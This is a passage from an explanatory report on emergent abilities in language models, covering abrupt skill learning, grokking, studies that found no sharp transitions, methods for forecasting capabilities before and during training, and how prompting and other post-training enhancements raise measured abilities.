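The models' attention patterns changed at the same moment. For each token, each of a Transformer's many attention heads assigns weights to the tokens before it and passes on information from them in proportion to those weights. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weights almost evenly. Afterwards, some concentrated on the previous token and others on the token to be copied. Such a pattern is "sparse" because nearly all of the weight falls on a few positions.

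Two changes that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Baherwani and colleagues tested the link with an intervention. They took the copy of the model saved just before the jump, replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the copy saved just after it, and changed nothing else. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. This is good evidence that the earlier copy lacked the right attention patterns, because the rest of its network could already use them.

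A simpler task shows why this kind of learning can be abrupt. Each training example was a row of 16 random bits, from which the network had to predict a second row. Each bit in the second row was 1 if an odd number of three particular bits in the first row were 1, and 0 otherwise. Finding only two of the three doesn't improve the network's predictions, because the third is random and reverses the answer half the time, so training doesn't reward partial progress. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and the network has to find the right one for each output bit.

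The loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped suddenly each time the network found the right bits for one position in the second row. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the heads towards the right bits, the network learned the task almost immediately. With rows of 32 bits, networks rarely learned anything within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one bit or on all 32. There are 32 ways to choose one bit, but about 600 million ways to choose 16.

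Many tasks reward a partial solution. For example, a model that knows half the vocabulary of a foreign language translates better than one that knows none. Abrupt learning is likely where an answer depends on a few particular pieces of information and having only some of them doesn't help.

### How sudden skills add up to a smooth loss

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, while some individual skills appear all at once. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues reconciled these observations by proposing that a network learns many separate skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. In their model, the network learns the most frequently useful skills first, and when skills are ranked by how often text calls for them, that frequency falls off as a power law.

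A simplified example shows how this gives a smooth curve. Suppose each token in a text requires exactly one skill, and the loss on the token is 1 if the network has that skill and 3 if it doesn't. Skill number k is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², so the first skill is needed four times as often as the second and nine times as often as the third. The table follows a network as it learns the skills in order.

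| Skills learned | Share of tokens that need a missing skill | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need skill 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.116 | 3 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 1.059 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 1.030 | 3 |
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.015 | 1 |

Each time the number of skills doubles, the gap between the average loss and its floor of 1 roughly halves. This is a power law, like the ones researchers fit to real models. But the loss on tokens that need skill 50 drops from 3 to 1 in a single step, which lowers the average by only about 0.0005.

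The model may also explain why some of the tasks sorted by Wei and colleagues improved smoothly while others jumped. The smooth ones may draw on many different skills, and the ones that jumped on only one or a few.

A smooth loss curve isn't evidence for the model, however, because the curve would be just as smooth if each skill improved gradually over its own range of scale. The evidence for discrete skills has to come from measuring them one at a time, which Baherwani and colleagues have done only for very simple skills.

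### Grokking

Jumps can also happen late in training, after a network seems to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic such as addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, and kept some of the sums back for testing. The networks soon got every training sum right but did no better than chance on the others. After much more training, they suddenly got nearly all of those right too.

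Nanda and colleagues (2023) explained one such case in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out the method that the network had eventually learned, which amounts to turning numbers into angles and adding them as rotations around a circle. They could then measure how much of that method was in place at each point in training, and they found that the jump had a long preparation:

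1. The network memorised the training sums. Its training loss fell almost to zero, but it had nothing to apply to new sums.
2. Training continued to shrink the network's parameters a little at each step, a common technique called weight decay. This favours a general method over memorised answers, because the general method needs smaller parameters. The general method built up gradually, but the memorised answers still interfered with it, so test scores stayed poor.
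3. The network lost its memorised answers, the general method took over, and the test score rose sharply.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reviews several studies of this kind and stresses the same pattern of hidden build-up followed by rapid consolidation. In the study by Nanda and colleagues, more lenient grading would not have revealed the build-up, because the network's answers to new sums were still bad. The quantity that changed steadily was inside the network, and the researchers found it only after working out the network's finished method. The next section considers whether such hidden precursors could help forecast an ability.

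Grokking differs from the sudden learning in Pythia, where loss on a particular task falls abruptly during ordinary training. In grokking, the training loss has already reached its floor and only performance on new examples changes. The comparison with large language models is also loose, because grokking usually requires a network to go over a small set of examples many times, whereas Du and colleagues, for example, used 93.4% of their training documents only once. Du and colleagues suggest that a large model might still finish learning some narrow pattern, such as addition, long before it has learned the text as a whole. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Abramov and colleagues produced grokking outside clock arithmetic, on questions that require combining several real-world facts.

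Hong and Hong's own experiment is weaker evidence. They trained one model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter, and saw a sudden change in the words it produced that didn't show up in its loss. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so this could easily be another effect of exact-match scoring.

### Studies that found no sharp transition

*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) found no sign of emergence in the code-writing model CodeGen, using either exact match or smoother metrics. It tested four versions of the model, with 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, translating code and describing code changes.

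Their test could hardly have found an emergent ability. They fitted a straight line through the four scores and called an ability emergent only if the scores were, on average, more than 0.10 away from the line on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores of 0%, 0%, 0% and 80% would be 0.096 away on average and count as ordinary growth. In their worked example, the exact-match scores on bug fixing were 0%, 0%, 0% and 1%, so perhaps none of these models was large enough for the task.

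Sun and Wang's *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities with a Comprehensive Statistical Analysis* (2025) is a much larger study. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang studied 1,186 models from a public leaderboard of open models with scores on six benchmarks, and 4,569 models with scores on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Scores changed gradually and unevenly with size. The gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores on three of the harder benchmarks declined beyond that point.

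This is strong evidence that, across a large and varied population of models, abilities don't suddenly appear at a particular size. It is weaker evidence about any one family. Different families gain the same ability at very different sizes, as the falling threshold for instruction following showed, and averaging jumps that happen at different sizes gives a gradual slope. Sun and Wang also fitted smooth curves, which can be steep but can't contain a step. Someone estimating an unfamiliar model's abilities from its size should expect the gradual relation, but a developer enlarging one particular model could still see a jump.

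Lu and colleagues raised a different objection in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2023). They concluded that apparent new abilities were really in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from solved examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four families of models on 22 tasks without examples, and the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two. One exception depended on memorised knowledge of Hinduism and the other on the grammar of made-up words. Lu and colleagues also concluded that training models to follow instructions had improved their scores without giving them real reasoning.

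Berti and colleagues object that later models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems, do far better than the ones Lu and colleagues tested. That makes the result out of date for current systems, but it doesn't prove that the 2022 jumps had some other cause.

If many abilities depend on in-context learning, they could still jump together when a model gets good at it. Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier research in which in-context learning improved sharply during training, when attention heads formed that copy patterns from earlier in the prompt. A model's need for examples is also little protection against harmful use, since any user can supply them.

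### From small models to frontier models

The most direct evidence for how sudden skills arise comes from small networks. The largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3, and they say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Du and colleagues studied models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they warn that there may be no further thresholds at greater scale. None of these experiments covers the long post-training that now produces much of the improvement in leading models.

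The results on seeds probably apply only partly to very large models. Zhao and colleagues found that runs become more reliable as networks grow, so a very large model should rarely miss a skill that much smaller models often learn. Chance would matter mainly for skills that a model is only just able to learn, and there will be some of these for any new frontier model. Developers can't afford to train dozens of copies to identify them, so if the one copy they have lacks a skill, they won't know whether another run with the same recipe would also fail to learn it.

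An index that combines many skills can rise steadily whether the separate skills arrive suddenly or gradually, as in the table of imaginary skills above. Epoch AI, a research organisation, merges scores on many benchmarks into one index. The best score on it has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, but this doesn't show whether the separate skills arrived gradually.

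## Whether a capability can be forecast before a model is trained

The argument's forecasting premise is that nobody can tell from smaller models when a new ability will appear. The evidence on jumps doesn't settle this, because a forecaster can foresee an abrupt change and miss a gradual one. The smooth curves in the 2023 reply don't settle it either, because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo drew them after the results were in. A forecaster has to predict a model's score before the model is trained.

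*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictability as a research field of its own, gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. In the paper's view, whether engineers can explain the failure afterwards matters less than whether they could have anticipated it. For legal liability, the paper suggests treating harm as predictable if "any available and conceivable diligent method" would have predicted it. By that standard, a developer can't call an ability unforeseeable just because it never tried to forecast it.

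### Two curves that start alike

Under the 2023 formula, the exact-match score on an answer of L tokens is about e^(−L × loss). To extrapolate the score, a forecaster has to know the loss on that particular task, how fast that loss falls with scale, and how long the answers are.

The table below shows two imaginary tasks with ten-token answers. Each model is trained with ten times as much compute as the one before. At each step, the loss halves on task A and falls by 11% on task B, the rate Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text.

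| Model | Loss per token, task A | Exact match, task A | Loss per token, task B | Exact match, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | under 0.0001% | 0.631 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.005% | 0.562 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8% | 0.445 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 29% | 0.396 | 1.9% |

On a test of 100 questions, models 1 to 3 would most likely get none or one right on either task. Model 5 scores 29% on task A and 2% on the other, although both loss curves are smooth. A forecaster could have told the tasks apart by using the loss figures, but not by using the exact-match scores alone. The score also depends on the length of the answers. If those in task A were 40 tokens long, model 5 would get only 0.7% of them right.

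All this assumes that the loss keeps falling at the same rate, and on real tasks it may not. Lourie and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 46 tasks and found that a straight-line law closely fit the results on 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. They note that a sudden improvement can follow a regular S-shaped curve that is still hard to extrapolate from its early part. The 39% also comes from fitting results that researchers already had, so it is weak evidence of how many of those tasks anyone could have forecast.

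Small changes in an experiment can also alter the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell as scale increased in one experiment but followed a clean scaling law in another that offered more answer options. On a reading test called CoQA, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code.

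### What counts as a forecast

To test a forecast fairly, researchers have to fix it before they see the result, aim it at a scale beyond their data, and give an error range narrow enough that the result could fall outside it. Few published predictions meet all these conditions. Most are backtests, in which researchers set aside the results of the largest models, fit a curve to the results of the smaller ones, and check whether it passes near the results they set aside. Backtests are useful, but the researchers could usually have seen those results while choosing the formula and the tasks.

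A forecast's reliability also depends on how far it extrapolates. A formula that works for a model with twice the compute may be useless for one with a thousand times as much. Expert panels and trend lines, which forecast when a model will reach a given score, need the same care. The methods below forecast the score at a given scale.

### From small models to GPT-4

OpenAI published the best-known forecast of this kind in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. Shortly after the training run began, its researchers forecast the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. They fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

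They also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and measured each model's pass rate on a problem, which is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. The average of the logarithms of these rates followed a power law in compute, which they extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They registered the forecast before training finished. It was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 fell short of it on the easiest problems. Berti and colleagues write that OpenAI anticipated GPT-4's performance from less than a ten-thousandth of its resources, but that figure applies to the loss, not to the coding forecast.

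OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was real but limited. It included only problems that every small model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so the ability was already there in a weak form. OpenAI also predicted the average of the logarithms of the pass rates, which differs from the score that people quote. If a model passes one problem 1% of the time and another every time, its ordinary average is 50.5%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 10%. OpenAI gave no error range and did not disclose the model's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. It also found that parts of BIG-Bench were in GPT-4's training data and left those results out, so GPT-4 couldn't be used to check results on the benchmark behind most of the 2022 cases.

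*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a backtest of a similar method on Pythia-12B, an open model trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. The researchers fitted their formula to saved copies of models below a compute limit, then lowered the limit step by step. The forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of Pythia-12B's compute. With only smaller models, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI's coding forecast extrapolated ten times further in compute. OpenAI may have had better-tuned small models or an easier target, but the published details don't show which.

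Loss itself becomes harder to forecast at long range. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and extrapolated them successfully to models about ten times larger. They then estimated the same law several times from separate samples of 128 training runs at each size. The estimates agreed well near the data but diverged further out, mainly because they gave very different values for the loss that no amount of scale can remove.

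Two curves can fit the losses of small models almost equally well and still predict different losses for a much larger one. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, have losses of about 3.0, 2.6 and 2.3. A curve with a floor of 1.0, whose gap above the floor shrinks by 20% at each step, gives 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. A curve with a floor of 1.6 and a gap that shrinks by about 29% gives 3.00, 2.60 and 2.31. Noise of 0.03 would be enough to hide the difference. At ten thousand times the compute of the third model, the curves predict losses of 1.52 and 1.79, and an ability could go from absent to fully developed between those two values.

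Lourie and colleagues recommend small experiments for choosing between model designs, where a researcher only needs to know which design reaches a lower loss. They are much more doubtful about using such experiments to forecast a model's abilities, because the link between loss and ability holds only for fixed training data, and developers often change their data.

### Measuring abilities that look absent

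An ordinary test can't measure the tiny success rates that a forecaster would need, because a model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts scores zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured these rates with a procedure called PassUntil. The model answers the same question until it has passed once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Its score is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts, so a model that first passes on attempt 50,000 gets 0.002%.

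They then derived a formula for the pass rate from the scaling law for loss:

pass rate = e^(−c × N^−α)

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants. Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a straight line, with ln(−ln(pass rate)) on one axis and ln N on the other. Suppose one model passes 0.001% of the time and a model ten times its size passes 0.01%. Then −ln(pass rate) falls by a fifth, from 11.5 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a fifth with each tenfold increase in size, the next four models will pass 0.06%, 0.3%, 0.9% and 2.3% of the time. A forecaster could predict the ability several models before a 100-question test recorded any passes.

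Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, and forecast the largest model's pass rates from those of the smaller ones. They tried both fitting one curve to the whole test and fitting a separate curve to each question.

| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
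| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05% error given in the abstract is the best of the four results. The same method was off by 19% on Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a string of emojis. Emoji Movie was the only one of the three tests that researchers usually cite as an emergent ability. The extrapolation was also short. The largest model in the fit had 1.5 billion parameters, and because the number of training tokens grew in proportion to the parameters, the target model used only about 2.6 times as much training compute.

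Forecasting was harder on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up an odd pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, the points did not lie on a straight line, and improvement sped up as models grew, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence" and regard it as the kind of emergence that is difficult to predict. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, and there were too few points to judge.

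Hu and colleagues prove that, under their formula, having several steps slows a task's improvement relative to a straight line, whereas others had used multiple steps to explain sharp rises. If each step improves along its own straight line, the easy steps provide most of the early progress and the hardest step then limits the whole task.

They suggest instead that a network may contain more than one mechanism for a task, with its score set by whichever works best. Suppose the two imaginary tasks above, A and B, were instead two mechanisms for a single task. The score would follow B's curve up to the third model and A's curve after that. A line fitted to the early points would predict about 2% for the fifth model, which would score 29%. Hu and colleagues found that a two-mechanism curve fitted their data better, but a more flexible curve usually does, and they call their check superficial.

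PassUntil also fails on multiple choice, since a model that knows nothing about a four-option question passes a quarter of the time. Distinguishing a true score of 26% from guessing would take roughly 7,000 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that the wrong options' probabilities matter too, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate every option's probability and know which would be highest.

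### Fine-tuning small models to see further

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, forecast the point at which scores leave chance, using only models that still score at chance. Their method relies on the fact that a little extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. It goes as follows:

1. Take copies of one small model, saved at intervals during its training, that all fail the task when tested with an ordinary few-shot prompt.
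2. Fine-tune each copy on the task, several times over, with different numbers of training examples. The fine-tuned copies begin to beat chance at a higher loss than untuned models would, and the more examples they get, the higher that loss is.
3. Fit a curve to the way this starting point moves. Snell and colleagues use E = k × (log D)^α + C, where E is the loss at which scores leave chance, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants.
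4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. The result is the loss at which an ordinary, untuned model should start to succeed.

The researchers tested this on four tasks, which were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and a set of school maths problems. They fitted the curve to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the true starting point on every task. They then left out the better copies to measure how early the forecast could have been made. The forecast worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on the maths problems, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

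The tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous for forecasts about models two to four times larger. In a separate test, Snell and colleagues equated a difference of 0.15 nats with increasing a model from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold increase in size. However, the rate comes from much larger models than the ones they checked, and many of their errors were well under the tolerance.

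In a separate test, Snell and colleagues made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero, including the one with 70 billion parameters. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. This is a proper forecast, but it applies only to larger models trained on the same data, and they had no such model to check it against.

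The method needs a few hundred worked examples of the ability, so a developer has to know which ability to look for. For a dangerous ability, someone would have to deliberately train models in it to find out when models would show it without that training. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents (systems that act over many steps) because agents combine many skills. Berti and colleagues describe a related approach by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who used scores on simpler tasks as proxies for a harder one and found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, though not impossible.

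### Forecasting one test from another

Most families of models contain only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that Finnveden and Owen had earlier extrapolated benchmark scores by fitting straight lines and S-shaped curves against loss or compute. Owen pooled public models from several families to get more data points, though families differ in how capable they become with the same compute. Snell and colleagues cite his results as part of the evidence that forecasts can be accurate once models have begun to score above chance.

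Ruan and colleagues dealt with the differences between families by using scores on common benchmarks instead of compute. They collected results for 77 models from 21 families and found that three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. One, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The researchers then fitted S-shaped curves relating the three scores to performance on harder tasks.

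For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and checked them on 30 larger ones. The harder tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, all of which Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent in 2022. The curves predicted the larger models' performance well, and far better than curves based on compute. For the arithmetic, they had to lower the compute cutoff to a quarter of the usual value, because by 2024 so many of the smaller models were nearly perfect at it that there was nothing left to forecast.

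In May 2024 the researchers published their fitted formulas as forecasts for future models. Four months later they checked the formulas against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and reported that they still held. This is a stronger test than most studies in this area provide.

However, this method can't by itself forecast what a model will be able to do before anyone has trained it. To forecast how well a model will unscramble words, Ruan and colleagues need that model's own scores on the common benchmarks. They forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent from curves fitted to weaker models, but they also needed GPT-4's results on simpler tests. The method is better suited to saving testers effort. If simple benchmarks predict the result of a laborious test of some hazardous skill, a developer can decide quickly which new models need the full test. For an untrained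 model, a developer could predict the combined benchmark scores from the compute used to train models in the same family, then predict performance on the hard task from those scores, but the forecast would contain errors from both steps.

### When the trend turns round

Extrapolation is least reliable when a trend reverses. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find such tasks, found one called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking regardless of its outcome. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes some successful forecasts, but cites this reversal as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

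The earlier scores gave no sign of a reversal, and a smooth metric wouldn't have helped, since extrapolating a smoothly falling curve predicts further decline. The report also says that performance on individual programming problems sometimes worsens with scale, although the average over many problems was regular enough to forecast. Averages are often easier to forecast, but a particular dangerous ability may be more like a single problem than an average.

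### Warnings during a training run

Developers who can't forecast an ability before training might still get a warning during it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small two-layer Transformers that differed only in their random seed. Each learned to copy repeated patterns from earlier in the text, an ability called induction. Other researchers had already identified its precursor, which is that some attention heads learn to look at the previous token. Howe's rule raised an alarm when a score for that behaviour passed a fixed level.

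The alarms came in almost the same order as the 30 models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the time the models took to learn the ability. A rule that used only the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but its median warning was 50 steps, so in practice it detected the jump as it happened.

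Howe tested his rule more strictly than is usual in this field. He froze it and applied it to 20 new runs in two new settings, and the ability appeared within the forecast interval in 19. He also trained models that could not acquire the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the rule raised no alarms on them. He then invented a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for reasons other than copying. There, the rule raised a false alarm on all ten models that could not learn to copy. A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, raised none.

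Halving the learning rate more than doubled the number of training steps between the alarm and the ability. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came fairly consistently 84% of the way through the training that led to the ability. If this held for a large model that acquired an ability on day 60 of training, the alarm would come around day 51.

There is little reason yet to expect that Howe's method would predict dangerous capabilities in frontier models. His evidence comes from a single-author preprint on one ability in very small models, and he registered his predictions in his own public code repository rather than with a third party. He says that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that a frontier developer has only one training run to learn from, without 30 others for comparison. In his experiments on grokking, the monitor that best avoided false alarms on familiar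 runs failed when he changed the training recipe.

Howe also describes a formula by Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) that predicts when copying will appear from settings that developers choose before training, such as how much text the model processes at each step. The formula can't account for differences between random seeds. Five versions of Pythia shared those settings and, as the formula implies, all learned to copy at about the same point, after roughly 2.1 billion tokens. Copying arrives abruptly even under a smooth metric, so it is a small example of an ability that appears suddenly but can be foreseen before training starts.

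### How much warning a forecast gives

Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute grows fivefold each year, so each method's range in compute can be converted into time. The table shows how far ahead researchers have tested each method, but each method may work further ahead than that.

| What researchers forecast | Reach in training compute | Time for the largest runs to grow that much | What the forecast required |
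|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on code | 10,000 times | 5.7 years | Small models trained by the same methods |
| GPT-4's coding pass rates | 1,000 times | 4.3 years | Problems that small models sometimes solve |
| Pythia-12B's pass rates | About 100 times | 2.9 years | Models close enough in compute |
| Very low pass rates (Hu and colleagues) | 2.6 times | 7 months | Up to 100,000 attempts per question |
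| The point where scores leave chance (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times | 5 to 11 months | A few hundred examples to fine-tune on |

The longer periods are too optimistic because each forecast assumes that developers won't change their data and methods, which they would do many times in four years. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pre-training and that further training on human feedback made little difference. But leading models' recent gains come increasingly from post-training, which none of these long-range forecasts covers.

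Researchers can forecast some capabilities before a model is trained, but not all. They can forecast loss well, and also scores on tasks that small models already manage occasionally, sometimes across a hundredfold or greater increase in compute. For abilities that small models seem to lack, they have forecast across a two- to fourfold increase, on tasks they had already chosen and knew larger models could do. They can't yet foresee that a trend will reverse or that a mechanism that matters only at larger scale will take over. None of the methods described here applies to an ability that nobody has thought to test.

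Most of the dangerous capabilities people worry about are complex, and small models fail at them completely, so the short-range figures are the relevant ones. None of these methods has forecast when an ability will rise above chance in a model trained with ten times the compute, an increase a developer might make between one model and the next. Testing copies saved during the training run could help. Snell and colleagues found that a saved copy behaves much like a smaller finished model with the same loss, so a copy saved after a third of the compute is spent may be close enough to the final model for a useful forecast.

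## Abilities discovered after training

All the forecasting methods above predict a score on a chosen test, with a chosen prompt. A finished model can still surprise its developer, because people keep trying it on new problems and in new ways. This can happen even if no ability jumps suddenly with scale. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict who would reoffend, and accuracy rose as the models grew. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk. When the prompt gave the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's 1.92. The models had this skill and this bias before anyone tested for them. Ganguli and colleagues think that large models probably have many other undiscovered skills like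 this.

Elicitation means the prompting, fine-tuning, tools and effort that people use to bring out what a trained model can do. Every test score depends on the elicitation as well as the model. The best-documented example is the effect of adding a single sentence to a prompt.

### "Let's think step by step"

Chain-of-thought prompting, which helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, originally required the tester to write out worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and instead began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". Once the model had written out its reasoning, they gave that reasoning back to it with a second prompt asking for the final answer. They mainly used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and they did not change its parameters.

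| Task | Asked directly | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic problems with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt helped on problems that needed several steps but not on questions of everyday knowledge. Some of the gains also depended on how the testers worded the request for a direct answer. In one puzzle, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each either flipped it or left it alone. It scored 12.8% on direct answers with one wording and 53.8% with another, compared with about 90% when it reasoned step by step. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the same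 change in wording moved the direct score by only 5 points, so the gain there hardly depends on the wording.

Kojima and colleagues tested 16 prompt sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone got 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8%, and a remark about a good restaurant got 17.5%, no better than adding nothing. A sentence about splitting the problem into steps, which other researchers had suggested in 2021 without measuring its effect across many tasks, got 72.2%. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automated search for a better wording, which found a longer sentence ending "to be sure we have the right answer". It raised accuracy to 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K, small gains compared with the original discovery.

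Two years after OpenAI introduced the original GPT-3, that model also did much better when the sentence "Let's think step by step" was added to its prompt. In the meantime, a careful tester following normal practice would have put solved examples in the prompt. In the 2022 experiments, accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, was 33.8% with eight such examples and 93.0% when the eight examples also showed the steps.

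The 2023 reply about metrics does not apply to this kind of surprise, because the model and the scoring rule stayed the same and only the input changed. Rescoring the direct answers with a smooth metric could show how close they came to the right digits, but it might not show how well the model does when it works through the steps first.

The prompt also changed the scaling curves. When the models were asked directly, their scores on the two maths sets stayed almost flat as model size increased, but with the added sentence, the larger models' scores rose steeply. Someone who extrapolated the flat curve would have correctly forecast the next model's score on the direct question but badly underestimated what that model could do.

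### Post-training gains as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked at improvements of this kind more generally. They call them post-training enhancements, and include prompts, tools, extra fine-tuning, programs that organise a model's work, and ways of choosing among several attempts. A ten-point gain in maths is hard to compare with a ten-point gain in reading, so they converted each gain into training compute:

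1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.

The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, researchers had a 6-billion-parameter model write 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, trained to judge solutions, picked one. This method beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is more than 26. The last column of the table gives the compute used per answer as a multiple of the usual amount.

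| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (share of original compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on maths and factual questions, none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 |
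| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Over 67 on hard maths, about 5 on other science | 10% | 1 |
| A program that lets GPT-3.5 plan, test and revise its code | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 |

Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs takes nearly two years to grow twentyfold. Snell and colleagues forecast at most 4.3 times ahead in compute, so one good enhancement can take a model past that range on a task where it helps.

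Individual figures are unreliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a technique tend to report the tests where it works best. A large gain can also mean that extra training compute does little for that task. On one maths test, a formula fitted to the results for cleaned text combined with a majority vote over many attempts gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they say some of these estimates seem implausibly high. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting was lower with newer models. They also suspect that gains shrink when people combine several enhancements, but they had too little data to say by how much.

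The measure often can't be used for agents. Many agent tasks involve running code or browsing the web, which a language model can't do alone, so no amount of training compute would match what the tools add. HumanEval is an exception, because a model can write the programs it asks for without tools. Many dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a network attack, do require tools, so the survey shows that enhancements matter for them but not how much.

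### Longer reasoning

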